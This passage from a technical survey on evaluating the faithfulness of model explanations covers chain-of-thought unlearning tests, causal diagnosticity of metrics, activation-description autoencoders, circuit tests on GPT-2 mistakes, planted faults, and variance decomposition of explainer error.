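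simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points. This score covers more than a single answer, and it would penalise an explanation that hides a hint if some of the similar questions lacked the hint. But the score again depends on the predictor. One that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, and a weak one may fail to use a good explanation. The paper averages over several predictors, which reduces the effect of any single predictor but doesn't remove mistakes they share.

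In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) change the model's weights instead of the text. If a reasoning step states that penguins can't fly, they train the model to unlearn that fact and check whether its answer changes. Unlike the tests that edit the text, this one can detect that a model used a fact without rereading it in the written reasoning. As Sun and colleagues point out, it covers only knowledge that the text states, so it can't reveal a hint the text doesn't mention.

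In the standard version of their score, a chain of thought counts as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. This favours long texts, because each step is another chance for unlearning to change the answer through accidental damage. If that chance were 5% per step, a text with ten steps would pass 40% of the time. Sun and colleagues also report the share of steps that change the answer, which in this example would stay at about 5% however long the text was.

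### One answer, two known reasons

To test faithfulness metrics, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create them by editing a model's knowledge in two different ways. Suppose one edit changes Rihanna's occupation to researcher and the other changes it to lawyer. Both edited models should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "She is a researcher" is faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second.

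Let M be an edited model, e the explanation that matches its edit, e′ the explanation that matches the other model's edit, and F the metric. Causal diagnosticity is the share of the n pairs in which the metric gives the matching explanation the higher score:

D(F) = (1/n) · Σ 1[F(eᵢ, Mᵢ) > F(e′ᵢ, Mᵢ)]

The bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. There are four tasks:

- **Fact checking** uses questions like the one about Rihanna.
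- **Analogy** asks which country goes with Paris if Athens goes with Greece. A model can answer "France" because both cities are capitals or, if an edit has moved the French capital elsewhere, because both are cities in those countries.
- **Object counting** asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is still two if an edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture.
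- **Multi-hop reasoning** uses 200 questions that require several facts, one of which the researchers alter in two ways without changing the answer.

They tested seven metrics: the four corruption tests, CC-SHAP, simulatability and counterfactual edits. Counterfactual edits insert a random word into the input, and an explanation counts as unfaithful if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word. The table gives the preprint's scores for Qwen2.5-7B (Q) and Gemma-2-9B (G). CC-SHAP appears twice because it works both for reasons given after the answer and for chains of thought.

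| Metric | Facts, Q | Facts, G | Analogy, Q | Analogy, G | Counting, Q | Counting, G | Multi-hop, Q | Multi-hop, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.345 | 0.898 | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.475 | 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
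| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.501 | 0.300 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.561 | 0.509 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318 | 0.939 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

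Zaman and Srivastava compare every score with 0.5, the score expected from guessing. No metric beats it by a statistically significant margin on all tasks and both models. Paraphrasing comes closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases but significantly so in only five. On multi-hop reasoning, no metric scores significantly above 0.5, though with only 200 questions a metric would need a score of about 0.57 to do so.

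The scores near zero are weaker evidence against these metrics than they appear, because the formula counts a tie as a failure. Simulatability and counterfactual edits give only a few possible values, so the two explanations often tie. A yes-or-no metric that scored each explanation by coin flip would rank the matching one higher only a quarter of the time. A score of 0.000 therefore means that counterfactual edits never ranked the matching explanation higher, not necessarily that they ranked the wrong one higher.

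The same problem affects the comparison between yes-or-no and graded corruption tests. For filler tokens on the fact-checking task, diagnosticity rises from 0.008 to 0.824 when the metric records how far the answer's probability falls, not just whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that graded metrics are more diagnostic. Graded metrics are more useful for ranking two explanations, but some of the improvement comes from breaking ties. Counting each tie as half a success would make the comparison fairer.

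### Did the edit take hold?

A failed edit would make a good metric look bad. If a model still treats Paris as the capital of France, the explanation that the researchers labelled unfaithful may be the faithful one. Suppose a metric picks the truly faithful explanation in a share a of the pairs, the edit works in a share q of them, and a failed edit reverses the correct order. Then

D = a·q + (1 − a)(1 − q)

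A perfect metric scores only q, so at q = 0.4 it scores below chance. At q = 0.5, every metric scores 0.5 regardless of its quality.

To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava measured the probability each model assigned to the two explanations, expecting the matching one to be more probable. It was for nearly all pairs in the fact-checking task, but for fewer than half in the analogy task. The analogy scores are therefore weak evidence about the metrics. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen could reflect differences in how the edits affected the models.

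The fact-checking scores are better evidence. If nearly all the edits worked there, failed edits can't explain why filler tokens scored 0.824 on Qwen and 0.280 on Gemma. The Gemma score is also too far below chance to be noise, and it means the metric usually ranked the wrong explanation higher. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting off an explanation can produce text unlike anything the model normally sees, a problem that also affects removal tests on images. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, may cause the same problem.

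Even this check of the edits is incomplete. In the main experiment, the researchers edited a model by stating the new fact in its prompt. A model can assign a high probability to "Rihanna is a researcher" because the prompt contains those words, without using the fact to answer the question. The researchers repeated three of the tasks by editing the weights instead. The metrics' scores were lower on average but correlated closely with those from the main experiment.

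The researchers also wrote the explanations from templates or with another model's help, to make sure each one stated its edit. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, the metrics generally scored lower, and the explanations often left out the edited fact in the analogy and counting tasks. If two explanations have the same content, failing to separate them isn't a flaw in the metric.

Zaman and Srivastava report in the published abstract that results vary across tasks and models and that filler tokens do best overall. In the preprint, filler tokens scored below 0.5 in four of the eight cases, so which metric is best is less certain than the general warning.

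### Training towards a metric

Sun and colleagues compare metrics by training models on them. They sample several chains of thought for each question, score them with one metric, and train the model to produce texts like the highest-scoring one. They then check whether the other metrics rise. They use three small models, two sets of questions and six metrics: the four corruption tests, CC-SHAP and the unlearning score. They leave out hint tests because the results depend on how the tester identifies an acknowledgement of the hint.

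| Trained on | Measured by | Cases with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| A corruption test | Another corruption test | 96 of 144 |
| A corruption test | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | A corruption test or CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |

If training moved the other metrics at random, about half of cases would show a gain. Training on the corruption tests does better than that, but not by enough to treat them as interchangeable, and Sun and colleagues conclude that they capture related but distinct properties. They recommend the unlearning score as a training target because its gains carry over most consistently. But the gains are small. On the science questions, training on filler tokens raised the unlearning score by 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 83% of the gain from training on the unlearning score itself.

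The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes this study and presents it as an examination of how reliable the metrics are. The study is good evidence that the metrics measure different things, but it has no known explanations to compare them with. Two metrics can rise together because training makes the answer depend more on the written argument, even if the argument still leaves out what prompted the answer.

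### Descriptions of activations

A natural language autoencoder describes activations without any human labels. One model writes a description of an activation, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the describer earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt version comes. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, evaluated such descriptions with three judges, each of which saw different information:

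- The utility judge saw only the description and answered questions about the source text, its continuation or the model's response.
- The source-support judge saw the description and the text that produced the activation, and decided whether the text supported each claim.
- The writing judge saw only the description and marked unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages.

The table gives results for four autoencoders that Anthropic released. In the continuation task, the judge had to pick the real next passage from ten candidates.

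| Model described | Properties of the text, correct | Continuation, correct | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions were very useful, yet most of their claims had no support in the text, a difference that a single quality score would have hidden. In one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. Such a description can still help a judge recognise the right continuation, despite the invented names.

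When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately. A different reward, which also credits descriptions for narrowing down the possible activations, reduced the problem. For Gemma-3-12B, it lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 77.8% to 60.8%, with almost the same accuracy on properties of the text.

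Lek and colleagues' main measure of utility compares the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer after reading the right description with the probability it assigns after reading a description of a similar text that has a different answer. Suppose the judge assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.5 without any description, 0.7 with the right one and 0.15 with the wrong one. The score is ln(0.7/0.15) = 1.54. Only ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 of this comes from the help the right description gives, and the other 1.20 comes from the harm the wrong one does. They report both parts, and most of the increase during training came from the harm done by wrong descriptions. More specific descriptions can therefore raise the score considerably while helping a reader only a little more.

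All three judges were the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so a tendency to score too strictly or too generously could affect every column. The size of the judge's error is unknown because the study relies on automated judgements. In the manual check described in the first section, judge error accounted for 11% of the zero scores.

Even a perfect judge of source support would not measure faithfulness. The source text is a data reference, and the model may have misread it. If the model's activation encoded "Kristopher Ellis", a description with that name would be faithful, but the judge would still mark it as contradicted. A supported claim can also be wrong about the model. The describer might correctly guess from the topic that a passage mentions a river, even though the activation does not encode the river.

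Lek and colleagues state that source support does not establish that a description matches the model's internal computation. Their judge doesn't assess claims about hidden computation or upcoming text, so the score leaves out the most informative claims about what the model is doing.

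## Which experimental designs separate the errors?

Lek and colleagues used three judges to score the same descriptions, but none of the scores shows whether a false claim came from the describer or from a language model that had misread its text. A fourth score would not show this either. To separate the errors, testers must either know part of the answer in advance or vary the explainer, the model, the reference or the choice of inputs one at a time.

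### One total and three unknowns

The first section divided the gap between an explanation e and a reference r into explainer error, model error and label error:

e − r = (e − a_f) + (a_f − a_g) + (a_g − r)

Testers can see e and r. On ordinary data, they can't see a_f, the attribution of the model, or a_g, the attribution of the labelling rule. Suppose an explanation gives a feature 0.7 and an annotator gives it 0.2. The total is 0.5, and very different situations produce it:

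| a_f | a_g | Explainer error | Model error | Label error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Scoring more images would only make the estimate of the total more precise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible accounts fit the evidence equally well. It distinguishes this from estimation error, which standard statistical practice can deal with, and from a mismatch between what a researcher measures and what they claim. Comparisons with randomised networks help with the mismatch but don't resolve non-identifiability.

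A tester who knows a_f can compute the explainer error, e − a_f, but can't separate model error from label error in the remainder, a_f − r. A tester who knows a_g can compute the label error but can't separate explainer error from model error. Computing all three requires both a_f and a_g.

The difference between two explainers' errors is easier to measure than either error alone. If explainers P and Q explain the same model and the tester uses the same reference for both, their total errors include the same model error and label error. Subtracting one total from the other leaves e_P − e_Q, the difference in explainer error. Zheng and colleagues relied on this when they added noise to heat maps and checked whether scores fell. But the difference doesn't show which explainer is closer to the model. If P gives a feature 0.7 and Q gives it 0.5, either value could be right.

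Changing the model is riskier because a_f appears in two of the three terms, which is why the fine-tuning experiment by Baniecki and colleagues could not separate model error from explainer error.

Tests that retrain the model have the same weakness. Akhavan Rahnama points out that an older test, which drops one column from a table and retrains, is roughly a controlled experiment because the same feature disappears from every row. ROAR, the "remove and retrain" test, blanks different pixels in each image, so it changes many things at once. A faithful explanation can also get a poor score because the retrained model uses a redundant feature that the original ignored (see the section on removal tests). *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) adds that this can also happen when the retrained model uses a useful feature that the original missed because it was underfitted.

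### Crossing explainers with models

A crossed experiment applies every explainer to every model. In this example, which uses invented numbers, model A relies on the intended feature and model B relies on a shortcut. The tester scores explainers P and Q against human annotations and then against a model reference. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Explainer and reference | Model A | Model B | Average |
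|---|---|---|---|
| P, annotation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Q, annotation | 0.7 | 0.4 | **0.55** |
| P, model reference | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.90** |
| Q, model reference | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Q scores higher against the annotations, but P is the better explainer. P scores only 0.1 on model B because it correctly identifies the shortcut, which the annotators did not mark. Q does better there because it wrongly assigns some importance to the intended feature.

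The tester can use model A to check the annotations. Model A uses the intended feature, so its model reference should match a correct annotation, and each explainer should get the same score against both. The scores in the table do match. If P had scored 0.9 against the model reference and 0.6 against the annotation, the tester would have reason to suspect label error.

Which explainer scores higher against the annotations also depends on the share b of tested models that use a shortcut. P averages 0.9 − 0.8b and Q averages 0.7 − 0.3b, so they are equal at b = 0.4. P scores higher on a benchmark where 30% of the models use a shortcut, and Q scores higher where 50% do, although the explainers are the same in both cases.

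Crossing is less informative without a model reference. If the tester knows only that A and B use different features, Q's small drop between them, from 0.7 to 0.4, is a warning that Q may be failing to show the difference. But P's large drop doesn't prove that P is faithful, because an explainer that returned noise for model B would also score badly there. To get the reference, researchers have to build the models or alter them in a known way, as Zaman and Srivastava did when they edited pairs of language models so that both models in a pair gave the same answer for different reasons.

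*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) comes close to a crossed experiment on real data. It applies LIME and SHAP to sets of similarly accurate models. One test takes pairs of models whose explanations name different top features and checks whether the models also differ in their sensitivity to those features. The test applied to 10% to 12% of cases with SHAP, but to almost none with LIME. On wine quality data, LIME named the same top feature for all 27 models on almost every input, so it scored a perfect 1.00. The paper attributes this score to a lack of disagreements to test, not to success. Without a model reference, we can't tell whether LIME hid real differences between the models or SHAP reported some that don't exist.

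### Scoring the model's mistakes

When a model is right, its answer is the correct answer, so an explanation can match the model simply by matching the task. Matching the model can be distinguished from matching the task only when the model is wrong.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test circuits in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. In the main task, a sentence mentions two people, such as Sara and Courtney, and stops just before naming the person Courtney gave a bone to. The model has to choose the next name, which should be Sara. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 test prompts. A circuit that always chose the correct name would therefore agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes.

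To run a circuit on its own, the researchers replaced the activity of components outside it with averages from similar prompts that mention three different names. They tested a circuit that other researchers found by hand and circuits from three automated methods: ACDC, the path-averaging version of attribution patching (EAP-IG), and Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep. The circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its mistakes.

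With two names to choose from, random guessing would match half of the model's mistakes. The circuits matched fewer because they tended to choose the correct name when the model did not. The usual faithfulness score, which compares the correct name's average lead in the circuit with its average lead in the full model, did not show this. The hand-found circuit scored 0.956, where 1 is a perfect match.

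These results could instead arise because a model's mistakes are often near ties, which a slight disturbance can reverse whether or not the circuit is faithful. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to pair each mistake with a correct choice that the model had made by about the same margin, and found matches for 805 of the 884 mistakes.

| Circuit | Mistakes matched, all prompts | Correct choices matched, similar margins | Mistakes matched, similar margins |
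|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

Near ties explain only a small part of the gap here, but they matter more on other tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B on difficult science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of all the model's correct choices and 54.9% of its mistakes. Among correct choices with margins similar to those of the mistakes, it matched 46.7%, so the gap disappeared. For Gemma-2-2B on easier science questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained at three circuit sizes after the same control. Without this control, testers could mistake a circuit's general trouble with close calls for a specific failure to explain mistakes.

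All three automated methods looked for circuits that reproduce the model's full output, right or wrong. But the model made mistakes on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts they used, so a circuit could leave out the components responsible and still match the model on almost every prompt. In a follow-up, the researchers gave mistakes half of the total weight in ACDC's search. The share of mistakes it matched rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but the share of correct choices fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

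Adding components to the hand-found circuit worked much better. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads whose inclusion would reproduce more mistakes, and added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model had got wrong:

| Circuit | Mistakes matched | Correct choices matched |
|---|---|---|
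| Original | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| Extended | 75.1% | 98.93% |
| Randomly extended, same structure | 17.3% to 41.3% | – |
| Original, biased towards the wrong name | 20.4% | 98.93% |

The last two rows show that neither the circuit's larger size nor a general preference for the wrong name can explain most of the gain. The extended circuit matched 137 more of the model's mistakes but 106 fewer of its correct choices. Overall agreement therefore rose by only 31 prompts in 26,000, or 0.12 percentage points, so a tester who reported one figure for all prompts would hardly have noticed the improvement on mistakes.

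Some of the added heads cause mistakes by passing information about the object, such as the bone, to heads that normally keep the model from repeating a name. Replacing this information with that for the word "snack" returned the circuit to the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases. This is evidence that the extension contains part of the real mechanism.

Zhang and colleagues regard matching mistakes as necessary but not sufficient for a good circuit, since a circuit could produce the same wrong name through a different computation. The result also depends on the replacement values. When the researchers replaced activity outside the circuit with activity from one other prompt instead of an average, the hand-found circuit matched 40.6% of the mistakes, but its agreement on correct choices fell to 91.2%.

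This design uses labels only to sort the prompts into correct choices and mistakes, but when the model is accurate, even a few wrong labels can make a large share of the apparent mistakes spurious. If a model answers 1% of questions incorrectly and, independently, 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, about half of its apparent mistakes are correct answers with wrong labels. The name task avoids this problem because a rule determines the correct name.

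### Planting one fault at a time

Testers can cause a model's mistakes instead of waiting for them. Adebayo and colleagues planted faults separately in the training data, the model and the test inputs, and examined up to 15 explainers. They used their bird-and-dog pictures for the training-data faults, a network trained on ImageNet for the model fault, and pictures of clothing for the unfamiliar test inputs. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. For a model without faults, the median rating was 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients.

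| Planted fault | Did heat maps reveal it? | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Each class always has the same background | Yes, they highlighted the background | 2, 2, 3 |
| 10% of training labels are wrong | No, maps looked much as they did with correct labels | 1, 2, 1 |
| Some layers have random weights | Not with guided backpropagation and similar explainers, whose maps hardly depended on the upper layers | Participants rejected the model |
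| Test images are unlike the training images | Hard to see, although the rankings of pixels changed | Participants did not recommend the model |

The participants judged the models mainly by their predictions. They confidently rejected models that gave wrong answers, but were less sure about the one that relied on backgrounds. Most noticed that its heat maps highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, yet some still recommended it. An explainer can therefore reveal a fault without leading users to act on it. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely more on heat maps in tasks where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

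The background experiment also shows how much a score can depend on the reference, even when the tester planted the fault. One reference spread all the credit evenly over the background. The other weighted the background by a heat map of the same scene without an animal. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture, had a similarity of 0.075 with the first reference and 0.98 with the second. The second reference allows more variation in which parts of the background an explainer highlights, but it comes from a heat map, so it is not independent evidence of what the model used.

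For unfamiliar inputs, the choice of metric was just as important. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits and compared its gradient maps with those from a network trained on clothing. The maps had a structural similarity of 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was only 0.001. Someone comparing the maps by eye might therefore see nothing wrong, but would conclude from the rankings that the two networks had almost nothing in common.

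If the planted fault is the only thing the tester changes, and the explanation changes by more than its normal variation, the fault must be responsible. If the explanation doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. A network that has memorised a wrong label may rely on the same feathers as before but output "dog" instead of "bird". Its correct heat map would then stay the same, and the failure to reveal the wrong label would be a limitation of heat maps in general, not an error by any particular explainer.

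Adebayo and colleagues also note that their categories may not capture faults with several causes. Planting two faults separately and together would address this. If wrong labels lower a score by 0.1 and a shortcut lowers it by 0.2, but both together lower it by only 0.05, their effects partly cancel, and testing one fault at a time would be misleading.

### Repeating the explainer and refitting the model

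In variance splitting, the tester runs the explainer repeatedly on one fixed model to measure the variation from the explainer, then refits the model on new data to measure the variation from training. This doesn't require a planted fault or a known mechanism.

*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) works this out for two explainers that describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Partial dependence is the basis of the PDP explainer mentioned earlier. In its basic form, it averages the model's predictions over the data while holding one feature at a value x. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the model's error increases. For both, the correct answer is the result of applying the same calculation to the true relationship between the features and the label.

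Let PD(x) be the partial dependence of the true relationship and PD_m(x) that of a trained model m. If we average over all the models that the same training algorithm could produce from new datasets,

average of (PD(x) − PD_m(x))² = (PD(x) − average PD_m(x))² + variance of PD_m(x)

The first term on the right is squared bias, the part of the error that all the models share. The second is the variation between models. An equivalent equation holds for permutation importance. In practice, researchers estimate both quantities from a limited sample, which adds a third source of error.

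Suppose repeated estimates for one fixed model have a variance of 1, while estimates that each use a refitted model and a new sample have a variance of 5. The explainer's sampling then accounts for 1 and training for the other 4. A larger explanation sample can reduce the sampling variance but not the training variance. The training variance isn't explainer error, since each refitted model may have a different correct explanation.

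Researchers usually have only one dataset, so refitted models share much of their training data and look more alike than they should. Molnar and colleagues apply a correction from earlier work. They estimate the variance of an average over m refits as

(1/m + n_test/n_train) · variance between refits

With 15 refits, each trained on 63.2% of the data and tested on the rest, the correction raises the factor in brackets from 0.067 to 0.649, which makes confidence intervals about three times as wide. In one simulation with random forests, 95% confidence intervals for partial dependence contained the target only 36% of the time without the correction and 83% of the time with it. When each refit used new data, they contained it 95% of the time.

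Averaging over refits can change what a researcher concludes. On a heart-disease dataset with 918 patients, a single random forest ranked cholesterol among the most important features. When Molnar and colleagues averaged over 15 refits, sex and an exercise measurement ranked higher. For all but two features, the confidence intervals included zero. A small bump in the estimated effect of age, at around 50, also became smoother, which suggests it was partly due to chance in training.

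Refits can't reveal bias, and neither can repeated runs on one model. Molnar and colleagues prove that partial dependence is unbiased if the training algorithm is. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to test and that common techniques such as LASSO violate it by design. LASSO shrinks a model's coefficients to make them less variable.

The simulations by Heiß and colleagues, whose decomposition appears in the first section, show how large this invisible part can be. In one simulation, two features had a correlation of 0.9, and a well-tuned XGBoost model produced a partial dependence curve with an average squared error of 0.301. Variance over 30 repetitions accounted for only 0.012 of that error. The other 96% was bias, which someone could not have seen without the true curve.

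For the same feature and type of model, accumulated local effects (ALE) had a bias of 0.147, compared with 0.538 for partial dependence. ALE adds up the changes in the prediction over small steps in a feature, using only data points near each step. Partial dependence also uses combinations of the two features that almost never occur in the data, so the model had little training data for them. The decomposition counts this bias as model error, but switching to ALE removed most of it, although the two methods also estimate different quantities. Whether to attribute the bias to the model or the explainer depends partly on whether it was reasonable to evaluate the model on such combinations.

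Heiß and colleagues also separated estimation variance from model variance by drawing 30 new datasets for each fixed model. With deliberately overfitted XGBoost models and a small validation set, estimation accounted for 13% of the variance of one partial dependence curve but about 67% for the corresponding ALE curve. The ALE figure is only a rough guide, because in some other cases the estimate of this part was larger than the total variance.

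Other researchers have applied the idea to more explainers. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) also covers SHAP and studies the uncertainty from filling in missing data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests whether sorting numerical features into bins changes SHAP and LIME explanations. It measures how much each explainer varies between random seeds and counts a difference only if it is larger than that variation. It also records whether the model's predictions stay the same for the same inputs, because a change would suggest that the model has changed, not just the explanation.

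*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) splits the variance in scores for automated descriptions of features inside language models by source. Across two language models and four scores, the choice of explainer accounted for only 5% to 11% of the variance. On one score for the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus, 39% came from the choice of text collection and 47% from the particular texts drawn from it. On another score, 57% came from paraphrasing. A team that compared two explainers using different texts could easily mistake the effect of the texts for a difference in quality.

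These percentages depend on which explainers the study compared. If all of them are equally bad, the explainer's share of the variance is close to zero, and adding an explainer that returns random words would increase that share. A small share therefore means the explainers did not differ much, and they could all be inaccurate.

Checking failures by hand can show why a particular explanation scored badly, which variance cannot. In the manual check of 100 zero scores described in the first section, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* attributed 27% to plain explainer mistakes. Another 18% involved features that were active too rarely to provide enough examples to learn from. The paper counts these as explainer errors too, but a better explainer might not have avoided them. Explainer errors therefore account for 27% or 45% of the zero scores, depending on whether the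 explainer is expected to succeed with too few examples.

### What each design can separate

The table covers the main designs. Every design also depends on a suitable metric and, for feature attributions, a suitable rule for assigning credit.

| Design | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test | No single error, but it avoids annotation errors and doesn't penalise reporting a shortcut | Explainer error and scoring error from altered inputs | The model responds sensibly to the altered inputs |
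| Agreement between explainers | A minimum for their combined explainer error | Errors they share; differences in what they measure | The explainers have the same target |
| Stability across similar inputs | No single error | Explainer error and real changes in the model's behaviour | Similar inputs have similar correct explanations |
| Human annotation | No single error | Explainer, model, label and scoring error | The model uses the same evidence as people, and the annotations are right |
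| Randomised model | Explainer error, if explanations stay the same when they should change | Explainer error and real similarity between the two models | The two models have different correct explanations |
| Synthetic data with a data reference | No single error, but it removes most label error | Explainer, model and scoring error | The model learned the rule that generated the labels |
| Known mechanism | Explainer error | Explainer error and effects of how the test model was built | Results carry over to ordinary models |
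| Explainers crossed with models | Explainer error, if a model reference exists; model error, if the labelling rule is also known | Explainer and model error, if no model reference exists | The tester knows how the models differ |
| Planted fault | The effect of one known fault on the explanation | An explainer that missed the fault and a correct explanation that didn't change | The fault took hold and nothing else changed |
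| Mistakes only | Failure to match the model, as distinct from failure to solve the task | Explainer error, near ties and effects of replacement values | The labels are right and there are enough mistakes |
| Repeated runs and refits | Random explainer error and variation from training | Every error that stays the same across runs and refits | The samples are new, or a correction allows for shared data |
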